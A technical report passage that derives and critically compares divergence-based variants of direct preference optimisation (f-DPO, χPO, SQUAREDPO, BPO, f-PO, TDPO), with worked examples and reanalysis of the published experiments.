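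The GPT-2 result, in which the probability of single-token responses rose, seems to contradict this. The two setups differ in the model, the words and the number of prompts, and neither paper isolates which difference matters. Both results are possible on Razin and colleagues' account, in which the outcome depends on the relative positions of the words' unembeddings. Similarly, a long shared ending made the preferred response's probability fall in GPT-2, yet edit distance did not predict such falls on UltraFeedback. Two free-form answers seldom match word for word after they diverge, so a low edit distance there probably reflects something other than a shared ending.

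Squeezing should be weaker when the dispreferred responses come from the model itself, because they are then fairly likely. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why DPO often works better on a model's own samples. But the refusal experiment used the models' own samples, and the displacement was severe, and the refusal rate collapsed. When Razin and colleagues trained on responses to the same benchmark from a varied set of other models, labelled by people, the preferred responses gained probability and the refusal rate did not collapse. In this setting, the similarity between the preferred and dispreferred responses mattered more than how likely the dispreferred one was. The comparison shows that sampling from the model does not by itself prevent displacement, but it does not refute squeezing, because the datasets also differed in how distinct their pairs were.

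Ren and Sutherland confirmed an earlier finding that the probabilities of both responses fall more steeply under DPO after longer supervised fine-tuning. This evidence is less decisive because both explanations predict it. The expected-fall argument predicts it because longer fine-tuning brings the reference model closer to the preferred responses. The squeezing explanation does too, since longer fine-tuning also makes the model's predictions more peaked.

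## Choosing a different divergence for the whole response

If the RLHF objective uses a divergence other than the reverse KL, a different function replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss. That function determines how far a response's probability must move from its value under the reference model before the training signal fades.

### From a divergence to a loss

Write t for the probability ratio π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so that the log-ratio of a response is log t. An f-divergence averages a function of this ratio over the reference model's responses:

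D_f( π_θ ‖ π_ref ) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(t)

The function f is zero at t = 1 and normally convex, which keeps the divergence from going negative. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the reverse KL, and f(t) = −log t gives the forward KL.

Wang and colleagues put D_f in place of the reverse KL. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the objective, so the derivative with respect to each response's probability must be the same number λ:

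r(x,y) − β f′(t) = λ

The difference between two rewards for the same prompt does not contain λ, just as it did not contain β log Z(x) in the derivation of DPO. Substituting this difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the f-DPO loss, with t_w and t_l for the ratios of the preferred and dispreferred responses:

L = −log σ( β f′(t_w) − β f′(t_l) )

For the reverse KL, f′(t) is log t + 1. The 1 cancels and the result is DPO.

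The derivation works only if the best policy gives every response a positive probability. A probability cannot fall below zero, so the derivative for a response at zero can be lower than λ by an amount that depends on the response, and this amount does not cancel. Wang and colleagues rule this case out with three conditions: the reference model gives every response a positive probability, f′ is invertible, and f′ is undefined at t = 0. Forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, meet the conditions on f. Total variation and the ordinary chi-squared divergence do not.

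*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that f need not be convex. If f′ has a limit at zero, the terms cancel if and only if that limit is minus infinity. In that case, raising a response's probability from zero initially reduces the penalty at an unlimited rate, so no finite difference in reward can make zero probability optimal.

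### What each divergence makes expensive

The quantity β f′(t), called the implicit reward, takes the place of the reward. The table gives it for β = 1, without constants that cancel. The last column is for a mixture of chi-squared and reverse KL.

| Probability ratio t | Reverse KL: log t | Forward KL: −1/t | Chi-squared mixture: t + log t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −10 | −2.20 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
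| 10 | 2.30 | −0.1 | 12.30 |

Under reverse KL, a tenfold rise and a tenfold fall in a response's probability each correspond to a change of 2.3 in reward. Under forward KL, the fall requires a much larger change than the rise, 9 compared with 0.9. Under the mixture, the rise requires the larger change, 11.3 compared with 3.2 for the fall.

These differences matter in training because the loss becomes small once the margin is large. With β = 0.1, a target margin of 1 and no change in the preferred response's probability, DPO reaches the target when the dispreferred response has become 22,000 times less likely. Forward KL reaches it when that response has become 11 times less likely. Making the preferred response more likely adds at most 0.1 to the margin under forward KL, but under the mixture, making it nine times more likely is enough to reach the target by itself.

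The choice of f also changes the balance between the upward push on the preferred response and the downward push on the dispreferred one. A small change in a response's log-ratio changes its implicit reward by β t f″(t) times as much, where t f″(t) is 1 for reverse KL, 1/t for forward KL and 1 + t for the mixture. If the preferred response is still at its reference probability and the dispreferred one has fallen to a tenth of its own, the upward push is as strong as the downward push under reverse KL, a tenth as strong under forward KL and 1.8 times as strong under the mixture. In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, the preferred response gained probability when the upward push was more than 1.5 times as strong as the downward push, so the mixture would have raised its probability and forward KL would have made it fall further. But when both responses have lost most of their probability,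 1 + t is close to 1 and the mixture behaves like DPO.

### Accuracy against diversity

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue dataset with six divergences. They sampled 25 responses to each test prompt and measured diversity in several ways. Self-BLEU is the overlap between the samples, so a lower value means more diversity, and distinct-2 is the share of word pairs that are different from one another. These are the results at a sampling temperature of 1:

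| Divergence | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

The rows marked α use a family of divergences with f′(t) = (1 − t^(−α))/α, which approaches the reverse KL's f′ as α goes to 0 and matches the forward KL's at α = 1. Forward KL produced the most varied text, but its accuracy was only about 54%. If accuracy is, as usual, the share of test pairs that the policy ranks correctly, guessing would give 50%.

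All six accuracies are whole multiples of 1/256, which suggests an evaluation on 256 pairs. The standard error would then be about 3 points, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon would differ by a single pair, and the order of the three α values would mean little. The 13-point gap between reverse and forward KL is too large to be explained by sampling error. However, the comparison reports one result per divergence with no sweep over β, and the same β is not equally strong under different divergences. With forward KL, the loss stops changing the policy after a much smaller shift, so part of the higher diversity and lower accuracy may come from a policy that has learned less.

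On the film-review task that Rafailov and colleagues had used, f-DPO reached higher rewards than PPO for a given amount of divergence when both used the same type, even though PPO had access to the true reward. The entropies ranked in the same order as in the dialogue experiment. PPO was unstable when the reward included a forward-KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty, because these penalties fluctuated much more than the reverse KL. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions with GPT-4 as the judge, f-DPO was comparable to or better than PPO.

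Wang and colleagues also study calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They prove that training can raise the expected calibration error by at most 2√(2·KL), averaged over prompts. This error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative when the KL is above 0.125. In their experiments, the error grew during training, but it grew less with a larger β.

### Why reverse KL can be too weak offline

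Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's true quality falls while its measured reward keeps improving. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, attribute much of it in offline training to the choice of divergence. A reward learned from the reference model's responses is accurate on average for those responses, and the policy then moves to others. To bound the damage, let e(y) be the error on a response and ε² its average square under the reference model. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

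average of |e| under the policy ≤ √C · ε, where C is the average of t over the policy's outputs

C is 1 when the policy equals the reference model, and C − 1 is the usual chi-squared divergence, up to a constant factor. Reverse KL averages log t instead, so it grows far too slowly to track this bound. If a policy gives half its probability to a response that the reference model produces once in a thousand samples, reverse KL is 2.8 and C is 250. If the reference model produces it once in a million samples, reverse KL is 6.2 and C is 250,000.

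Huang and colleagues therefore want to penalise the chi-squared divergence, with f(t) = ½(t − 1)². The derivative of f is finite at zero, so the normalising terms do not cancel. To restore the cancellation, they add the reverse KL term, t log t, which gives f′(t) = t + log t. Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) is DPO with t + log t in place of log t, and it also clips the margin. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the mixed penalty can multiply a response's probability by at most 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. Under reverse KL, the limit is of the order of e^(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these expressions equal 11 for the mixed penalty and about 22,000 for reverse KL.

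The coverage guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. With a suitable β, the trained policy's average true reward falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

√( C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

where n is the number of pairs, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent and δ is the allowed chance of failure. If the data cover π* half as well, so that C(π*) doubles, matching it to the same accuracy takes twice as many pairs. For DPO, the required number of pairs depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class, even when the policy worth matching is well covered.

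The guarantee has demanding assumptions. Preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards, and both responses in each pair must come from the reference model. The model must be able to represent the optimal policy, training must find the best fit, and differences in implicit reward must be bounded. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The best β depends on C(π*), which is not known in advance. A default proportional to 1/√n gives a weaker guarantee, with C(π*) outside the square root. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have such a guarantee for general preferences, because these preferences may be circular.

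They illustrate the problem with four responses. In a version with n = 10, the reference model writes a decent response (true reward 0.5) 50% of the time, a common bad one (reward 0) 40% of the time, and two rare ones, one excellent (reward 1) and one bad (reward 0), 5% of the time each. If no pair contains a rare response, the data cannot show which of the two is excellent, and the learned reward may swap them. If it does, DPO's solution at β = 0.1 gives the rare bad response a probability of 94%, and the average true reward drops from the reference model's 0.30 to 0.03. χPO gives that response 26% and the decent one 72%, for an average of 0.36. DPO also lowers the probability of both responses that do occur in the data, so the example reproduces likelihood displacement without considering gradients.

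With a better β, DPO does almost as well as χPO here. Its best average is about 0.34, near β = 0.55, against about 0.37 for χPO near β = 0.14. As n grows and the rare responses become rarer, DPO with β = 1/log n falls short of the decent response by only about 1/√n, the same rate as χPO. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to support their claim that no β lets DPO match χPO in general.

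Their experiment shows a similar advantage in tolerance to settings. They trained Pythia 1B on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge, and report win rates against a baseline over three seeds:

| β | Epochs | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
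| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At its best setting, DPO matched χPO within the error. DPO collapsed with a weak constraint or long training, while χPO lost little or nothing except at β = 0.05 and four epochs. At the same β, χPO also stayed closer to the reference model in reverse KL, so a larger β would give DPO some of the same robustness. The experiment supports χPO as a safer choice when tuning takes a lot of compute, but it does not show that χPO performs better at its best setting.

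### Heavy-tailed reward errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a different weakness of the KL penalty. If errors in the reward have a heavy tail under the reference model, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high measured reward with an arbitrarily small reverse KL, without any gain in true quality. A tail is heavy if the chance of an error above s falls more slowly than any exponential function of s.

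For example, suppose that chance is 1/s³. Take a policy that samples from the reference model 99.9% of the time and otherwise picks a response whose error exceeds one million. Its reverse KL is at most 0.001 × log(10¹⁸), or 0.041. Errors above one million average 1.5 million under this tail, so the average measured reward rises by about 1,500. If true quality is bounded, it hardly changes, because 99.9% of responses still come from the reference model. With an exponential tail, e^(−s), the reward gain is about 1,000 and the KL bound is also 1,000, so the policy no longer combines a large reward gain with a small KL.

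The argument assumes that the measured reward has no upper limit and that the responses with extreme errors are not also extremely good. A bounded reward, which Huang and colleagues assume, rules out the strict form of the failure. A chi-squared penalty also prevents it if the reward has finite variance, because the gain in average reward cannot exceed √(C − 1) times the reward's standard deviation under the reference model. In the example, C is about 10¹².

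### Displacement-resistant divergences

Pipano and colleagues ask which functions f might prevent likelihood displacement. They start from a modified objective whose penalty sums only over the responses in the dataset, and prove that it leads to exactly the same f-DPO loss as the full objective. In the modified problem, probability on unseen responses costs nothing. If the best unseen response has a reward r̂ at least as high as those in the pair, the optimum satisfies

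f′(t) = ( r(x,y) − r̂ ) / β ≤ 0

for each response in the pair. For the functions compared here, f′ is negative only to the left of f's minimum, so t cannot exceed the value at which f is smallest. For t log t, this value is 1/e, and both responses end at 37% of their reference probability or less. For the chi-squared mixture the ceiling is 57%. A necessary condition for avoiding such a forced fall is that f has its minimum at t = 1 or above, and Pipano and colleagues call functions that meet it displacement-resistant.

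This condition depends on how one writes f. Adding c(t − 1) to f, for any constant c, leaves the full divergence unchanged, because both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the extra term sums to zero. For example, t log t and t log t − t + 1 both give the reverse KL. Their derivatives differ by a constant that cancels in the loss, so training would be identical with either. But t log t has its minimum at 1/e and fails the condition, while t log t − t + 1 has its minimum at 1 and passes.

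The difference comes from the modified objective. When the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, the extra term no longer sums to zero and instead penalises or rewards their total probability. Changing c therefore changes the modified problem and its optimum, but not the loss. This is another form of the underdetermination of the DPO loss. The loss has many minimisers, and each version of the modified problem picks out some of them. The condition shows that certain bad solutions are compatible with a loss, but not which solution training will find. It also does not distinguish DPO from a displacement-resistant method unless one fixes the form of f.

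Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the condition is sufficient, and the equation above shows how it can be insufficient. They use f(t) = ½(log t)², which has its minimum at 1. If β = 0.01 and an unseen response has a reward only 0.1 higher than the preferred one, the optimum of the modified problem still cuts the preferred response's probability to 17% of its reference value.

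### SQUAREDPO in practice

This choice of f gives f′(t) = (log t)/t, and the loss is

L_SQUAREDPO = −log σ( β (log t_w)/t_w − β (log t_l)/t_l )

The method resembles DPO with a separate coefficient, β/t, for each response. When the preferred response loses probability, its coefficient grows, which Pipano and colleagues expect to raise that probability again. But the dispreferred response's coefficient also grows, usually by more, and this strengthens the downward push.

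The implicit reward peaks at t = e and then declines, so a response that has become twice as likely has the same implicit reward as one that has become four times as likely. Once the preferred response exceeds e times its reference probability, the loss lowers its probability. Because f is not convex, a policy can satisfy the equation from the derivation without being optimal.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the Reddit summaries for four epochs. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights, and set β to 0.01 for every method. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries of 512 validation posts with the starting model's, and the table gives the win rates.

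| Epochs | SQUAREDPO (%) | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 ± 0.7 | 51.2 ± 0.8 | 51.8 ± 1.0 |
| 2 | 50.6 ± 1.1 | 48.9 ± 1.1 | 45.0 ± 1.1 |
| 4 | 51.0 ± 0.7 | 48.3 ± 1.1 | 34.7 ± 1.3 |

Preferred responses still lost probability under SQUAREDPO, but much less than under DPO. Of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing probability in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SQUAREDPO. With Qwen2 0.5B on UltraFeedback, these figures were 35.57% and 1.64%. After one epoch, SQUAREDPO, χPO and DPO had nearly the same scores on general benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures wins against a strong model, their length-controlled win rates were 29.2%, 29.3% and 29.6%, respectively.

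SQUAREDPO prevented the collapse, but its win rate never rose much above the 50% an unchanged model would score. Using the same β for each method probably contributed to both results. At β = 0.01, if the preferred response stays at its reference probability, SQUAREDPO reaches a margin of 1 once the dispreferred response's probability falls roughly thirtyfold. DPO needs the log-ratios to differ by 100 to reach the same margin, which is a factor of e¹⁰⁰ between the probability ratios. SQUAREDPO's training signal can therefore fade after the model's probabilities have changed far less. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune SQUAREDPO, so the model might learn more with other settings. A fairer test would compare the methods at equal drift, or with the best β for each.

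### Changing the loss but not the target

Even with unlimited data, f-DPO leads to a different policy from DPO because it solves a different objective. Huang and colleagues consider this an advantage, since they think reverse KL sets the wrong target. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bregman preference optimisation (BPO), which keeps DPO's target but changes how the loss measures the distance to it.

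With u for the DPO margin, they define the model's ratio as R = e^(−u). At DPO's optimum, R equals the odds that the dispreferred response would win if annotators judged the pair again. A Bregman divergence can measure the mismatch between R and these odds. It takes a strictly convex function h and measures how far h lies above its tangent line. The true odds are unknown, but multiplying by them converts an average over pairs in the recorded order into an average over the same pairs in reverse, where R becomes 1/R. This gives a loss that needs only the data:

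L_BPO = h′(R) R − h(R) − h′(1/R)

One choice of h turns this into log(1 + R), the DPO loss. Every valid h has the same optimum if the model is flexible enough and the data represent the true preference probabilities.

With a finite dataset, the choice of h matters because it determines how strongly each pair contributes to the gradient. For instance, h(R) = R log R − R gives the loss e^(−u) − u. At u = 5, its derivative with respect to the margin has a size of 1.007, compared with 0.007 for DPO, so pairs that the policy already separates well keep pushing the margin up. If each pair had many labels, the occasional reversed label would balance this, but a pair with a single label has no reversed label to do so. Kim and colleagues propose a version with one parameter for how the weight changes with the margin and another for the size of the gradient.

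They report that versions of BPO improved both the win rate and the entropy of Pythia 2.8B over DPO in dialogue, while f-DPO increased diversity but lowered the win rate. Their best model, trained from Llama 3 8B Instruct, had a length-controlled win rate of 55.9% on AlpacaEval 2. For a single pair, BPO's gradient always points in the same direction as DPO's, so any effect on displacement must come from how BPO weights different pairs and when the gradient shrinks.

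Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, also keep DPO's optimal policy as the target, but use an f-divergence to measure the distance between the policy and that target. The full method needs a reward model and several responses per prompt to estimate the normalising sums. With only a labelled pair, it treats the preferred response as having a probability of 1 − ε of winning, for a small ε, and minimises

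(1 − ε) f( σ(u)/(1 − ε) ) + ε f( σ(−u)/ε )

For f(t) = −log t, this becomes the DPO loss as ε goes to zero. Han and colleagues call this case reverse KL, but it averages over the target's outputs, so it is forward KL in this report's terminology. This divergence is separate from the reverse KL to the reference model, which still defines the target. Their best results came from an α-divergence, which gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a length-controlled win rate of up to 45.3% on AlpacaEval 2. This figure and BPO's come from different papers, so they can't be used to rank the two methods.

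For any strictly convex f, the pairwise loss is smallest when σ(u) = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, this happens at a margin of u ≈ 4.6, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Kim and colleagues object that the pairwise version no longer guarantees DPO's optimum, because it replaces the true preference probabilities with one fixed value for every pair. Like BPO, the pairwise loss depends on the two responses only through u, so it shares DPO's underdetermination.

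## Adding a divergence penalty at every token

The f-DPO losses, like the DPO loss, depend only on the probabilities of two complete responses. Zeng and colleagues' token-level direct preference optimisation (TDPO) adds a term that also depends on the probabilities of the other tokens in the vocabulary at every position.

### Generation as a sequence of decisions

Zeng and colleagues treat text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choices. The state s is the prompt followed by the tokens written so far, and the action a is the next token. Each token has a reward R(s,a), and a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards. These token rewards are unobserved, but the derivation only requires that they exist.

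In this notation, the sequential KL of a response is

D(x,y) = Σ_i KL( π_ref(·|s_i) ‖ π_θ(·|s_i) )

where s_i is the prompt followed by the first i − 1 tokens of y. The log-ratio of a response is also a sum over positions, but at each position it involves only the token that the response contains. Suppose the reference model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the policy gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the response contains the first token. The log-ratio at this position is zero, as if nothing had changed, while the KL is 0.42.

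DPO already runs both models on both responses, so computing the sequential KL requires no sampling or further model evaluations, but it does require the full distribution over the vocabulary at each position. A later method, the sequential risk ratio, replaces the average over the vocabulary with a risk measure.

### What sequential KL estimates

The sequential KL of a response in the dataset is neither the forward nor the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over whole responses. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, set out the identity that connects them. For any two language models a and b,

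KL( a ‖ b ) = E[ Σ_i KL( a(·|s_i) ‖ b(·|s_i) ) ], with y drawn from a

The sequential KL equals the forward KL on average only when the reference model generates the responses, because the responses must come from the first model in the divergence. For the reverse KL, the policy must generate the responses, and the two models must also swap places inside each term.

Preference datasets often contain responses from other models or from people. Even if the reference model wrote both responses in every pair, annotators sorted them by preference, so neither the preferred nor the dispreferred responses alone are a representative sample of its output. In that case, estimating the forward KL requires averaging over both sets.

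The average sequential KL can depend heavily on where the responses come from. Suppose both models begin with a rare opening 1% of the time and differ only after it, where their token-level KLs sum to 2. The forward KL is then 0.02. The average sequential KL is 2 if every response in the dataset has the rare opening and 0 if none does. A penalty on sequential KL therefore limits drift along the texts in the dataset but can miss drift in texts that only the policy would write.

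### Faster drift on dispreferred responses

TDPO began with an experiment on DPO. Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large with DPO on the same IMDb film-review task as Rafailov and colleagues, and found that the sequential KL grew much faster on dispreferred responses than on preferred ones. They conclude that DPO doesn't effectively control drift on dispreferred responses, and suggest that the mode-seeking reverse KL may be responsible.

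However, DPO doesn't compute the reverse KL during training, and its gradient offers a more direct explanation. Suppose again that every context has free logits. Pushing down a dispreferred token changes that token's logit in proportion to π_θ − 1 and every other token's logit in proportion to π_θ, where π_θ is the token's probability under the policy. If each token appears in dispreferred responses as often as the reference model would choose it, the average change in its logit is proportional to π_θ − π_ref. This is the direction in which the forward KL at that position grows fastest.

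On a preferred response the signs flip, and the average push reduces the forward KL. DPO therefore trains the model to imitate reference-like text on preferred responses and to move away from it on dispreferred ones. This explains why the two curves differ, but not all of their growth. The sequential KL can also rise on preferred responses, because real models share parameters across contexts and because preferred tokens are not perfectly typical of the reference model.

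### Deriving the token-level loss

The derivation needs three quantities from reinforcement learning. Q_ref(s,a) is the average reward still to come if the next token is a and the reference model writes the rest. V_ref(s) is the average of Q_ref(s,a) when a is sampled from the reference model. The advantage, A_ref(s,a) = Q_ref(s,a) − V_ref(s), is how much better a is than the reference model's average choice.

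At every prefix in the dataset, Zeng and colleagues want the policy to maximise

E[ A_ref(s,a) ] − β · KL( π_θ(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s) ), with a drawn from π_θ

They borrow the form of this objective from trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move a policy. They also prove that a policy whose average advantage is non-negative at every state earns at least as much total reward as the reference model.

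The solution follows from the same algebra as in DPO. V_ref(s) does not depend on the choice of token, so it drops out, and the best policy is

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( Q_ref(s,a)/β ) / Z(s)

Taking logarithms and solving for Q_ref gives

Q_ref(s,a) = β log[ π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ] + β log Z(s)

In DPO the two responses share a normalising term, Z(x), which cancels. With a penalty at every token, each prefix has its own Z(s), and the two responses have different prefixes once their tokens differ. Adding up Q_ref along each response would therefore leave two different sums of β log Z(s), and computing them requires knowing Q_ref.

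Subtracting the state value removes the problem at each position separately. Averaging the formula for Q_ref over the reference model's next token gives V_ref(s). The average log-ratio under the reference model is minus the forward KL, so

V_ref(s) = −β · KL( π_ref(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s) ) + β log Z(s)

The same β log Z(s) appears in both formulas, and the advantage does not contain it:

A_ref(s,a) = β log[ π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ] + β · KL( π_ref(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s) )

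The two-response example from the derivation of DPO can serve as a check if each response is treated as a single token. The reference probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the values of Q_ref are 0 and 1, and β is 1. V_ref is then 0.2, so the advantages are −0.2 and 0.8. The log-ratios under the optimal policy were −0.295 and 0.705, and the forward KL is 0.095. Adding this KL to each log-ratio gives −0.2 and 0.8, which match the advantages.

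The last step is to connect advantages to preferences. Generating token a in state s earns R(s,a) and leads to the next state s′, so Q_ref(s,a) = R(s,a) + V_ref(s′), and the advantage is R(s,a) + V_ref(s′) − V_ref(s). When we sum the advantages along a response, every state value between the prompt and the end is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel. The value at the end is zero, so the sum is r(x,y) − V_ref(x), where V_ref(x) is the value at the prompt. The two responses in a preference pair share V_ref(x), so the difference between their rewards equals the difference between their summed advantages.

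Write D_w and D_l for the sequential KL of the preferred and the dispreferred response. Putting the policy π_θ in place of π* and substituting into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss of TDPO1, the first version of the method:

L_TDPO1 = −log σ( u − δ ), where δ = β D_l − β D_w

The objective contains a reverse KL and the loss contains a forward one, because V_ref averages over the reference model's choices.

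TDPO1 also has a different optimal policy from DPO, except when each response is a single token. In that case both responses have the same prefix, so δ is zero and the two losses are identical. For longer responses, TDPO scores each token by the expected reward if the reference model writes the rest, while DPO's optimum accounts for the policy's own, better continuations. Suppose the reference model starts with token A or B equally often. After B the reward is always 0.5, and after A it is 1 or 0 with equal chance. Both tokens have a Q_ref of 0.5, so TDPO's optimal policy keeps each at 50%. At β = 0.1, DPO's optimal policy chooses A 98.7% of the time because it can then pick the continuation with reward 1. The average reward is 0.75 for TDPO's optimum and 0.99 for DPO's. The token-level objective is therefore more conservative than the original one, even with perfect data.

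### The sign problem and the second version

The δ in TDPO1 contains D_w with a minus sign, and the loss subtracts δ. The policy can therefore lower the loss by increasing its divergence from the reference model along the preferred response, which is the opposite of what a constraint should do. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the role of V_ref as a baseline. Training can make a preferred token look better than average by raising its log-ratio or by lowering the average log-ratio over the vocabulary, and the second change increases the forward KL. They expect this increase to speed up training, but they prefer stability.

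TDPO2 keeps the value of D_w but blocks its gradient with a stop-gradient, written sg, and scales the whole term by a coefficient α:

L_TDPO2 = −log σ( u − α( β D_l − sg(β D_w) ) )

∇L_TDPO2 = −σ( −u + αδ ) [ ∇u − αβ ∇D_l ]

TDPO2 reduces to DPO when α = 0. When α is positive, the gradient of D_l pulls the policy back towards the reference model along the dispreferred response. D_w affects only the size of the update, so TDPO2 does not directly limit drift on the preferred response, except on any opening tokens the two responses share.

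The two KLs are equal at those shared tokens. In TDPO1 they cancel completely, so probability can move from both responses to a third without changing δ. In TDPO2 their values also cancel, but the gradient of D_l remains and opposes such a move. Both responses always share the prompt, so this applies at least to the choice of the first token.

TDPO1 is the negative log-likelihood of the preferences under the model derived above, but TDPO2 is not, because α and the stop-gradient do not follow from the derivation. Minimising TDPO2 is therefore not guaranteed to produce the policy π*, even with unlimited data.

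Implementing the loss requires some care because the code in the paper's appendix does not match its equations. The equations sum the log-ratios and KLs over positions before applying the sigmoid. The code computes these terms at each position but never sums them, so as printed it applies the sigmoid to every position separately.

### One position, and a hundred

For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at one position in the preferred response and at one in the dispreferred response. The policy's probabilities differ slightly from these at the preferred position and much more at the dispreferred one.

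| | Policy's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the preferred prefix | 0.6, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| After the dispreferred prefix | 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.250 | 0.203 |

For the second row, the forward KL is 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.15) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.05) = −0.235 + 0.208 + 0.277 = 0.250. The two directions of KL are nearly equal while the policy is close to the reference model and differ more as it moves away. Zucchet and Linderman prove more generally that both directions have the same gradient to first order near the point where two models match. The choice of forward KL in TDPO therefore matters only once the policy has drifted from the reference model.

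Suppose each response has 100 such positions, with β = 0.1, α = 0.5 and u = 1. Then D_w is 2.1, D_l is 25.0 and δ is 2.29. DPO would give this pair a weight of σ(−1) = 0.269. Under TDPO2 the weight is σ(−1 + 0.5 × 2.29) = σ(0.146) = 0.536, about twice as large. (Under TDPO1 it would be 0.784.)

The weight multiplies the entire bracket in the gradient, including ∇u. Because the penalty is inside the sigmoid, it also strengthens the update that separates the two responses and caused the drift. To bring the weight back to 0.269 without reducing D_l, training would have to raise u to 2.15, which means the log-ratios would differ by 21.5 instead of 10.

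The net effect on drift can be small. If the dispreferred tokens are typical of the reference model, the average outward push on the three logits at the dispreferred position is proportional to the policy's probabilities minus the reference model's, or (0.3, −0.15, −0.15). The gradient of the penalty is −α times the same vector, so α = 0.5 removes half the push. But the weight has also about doubled, so the first logit moves by 0.269 × 0.3 = 0.081 under DPO and by 0.536 × 0.15 = 0.080 under TDPO2, in units of β times the step size. In this example, the larger weight cancels nearly all of the extra restraint on the dispreferred side, and it makes the push on the preferred response about twice as strong.

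This calculation treats the logits as free and covers only one step, so it doesn't predict a whole training run. But it suggests why α needs tuning. At α = 1 the average outward push disappears, and above 1 it becomes an inward pull that resists the preference update.

### Results on film reviews and dialogue

On IMDb, Zeng and colleagues compared the methods at β = 0.1, plotting average reward against average sequential KL throughout training. At a given sequential KL, TDPO1 reached a higher average reward than DPO, and TDPO2 reached a higher one still. TDPO2 also kept the sequential KL more balanced between the two sets of responses. Zeng and colleagues tried α values of 1, 1.5, 2 and 5, found that higher values made the reward harder to optimise, and used 0.5 in their other experiments.

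The comparison somewhat favours TDPO because it measures drift with the kind of quantity that TDPO penalises. It also uses a small model and only one value of β for DPO.

They then trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, starting from a reference model fine-tuned on the preferred responses. Accuracy compares the model's behaviour with the preferred responses in the test set, and entropy measures the diversity of 25 sampled responses.

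| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO with forward KL | 54.71 | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08 | 4.727 |
| TDPO2 | 67.33 | 4.915 |

TDPO2 scored highest on both measures, so it appears to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and diversity seen with f-DPO. But the DPO baseline looks weak. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with the same base model and dataset, DPO reached 67.19%, nearly the same as TDPO2 here. Forward KL scored about the same in both papers. If both measure accuracy the same way, much of TDPO2's lead over DPO may come from the settings used for DPO here. The table also gives no error bars.

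The evidence that the penalty caused the higher entropy is stronger. Zucchet and Linderman studied distillation, in which one model learns to match another's next-token distributions. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to imitate larger ones on mathematics problems. Minimising the forward KL at each token raised the smaller model's entropy and minimising the reverse KL lowered it, whichever model had written the responses. The direction of the KL had two to three times as large an effect as the source of the responses. Preference training adds a strong push that distillation lacks, so the finding supports the direction of TDPO's effect on entropy but not its size. Higher entropy also doesn't guarantee useful variety, since incoherent text has high entropy too.

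At a sampling temperature of 0.75, DPO and both versions of TDPO won at least half of their comparisons against the dataset's preferred responses, with GPT-4 as the judge. On MT-Bench, TDPO2 had a higher win rate than the fine-tuned starting model, PPO, DPO and TDPO1.

### Tests by other researchers

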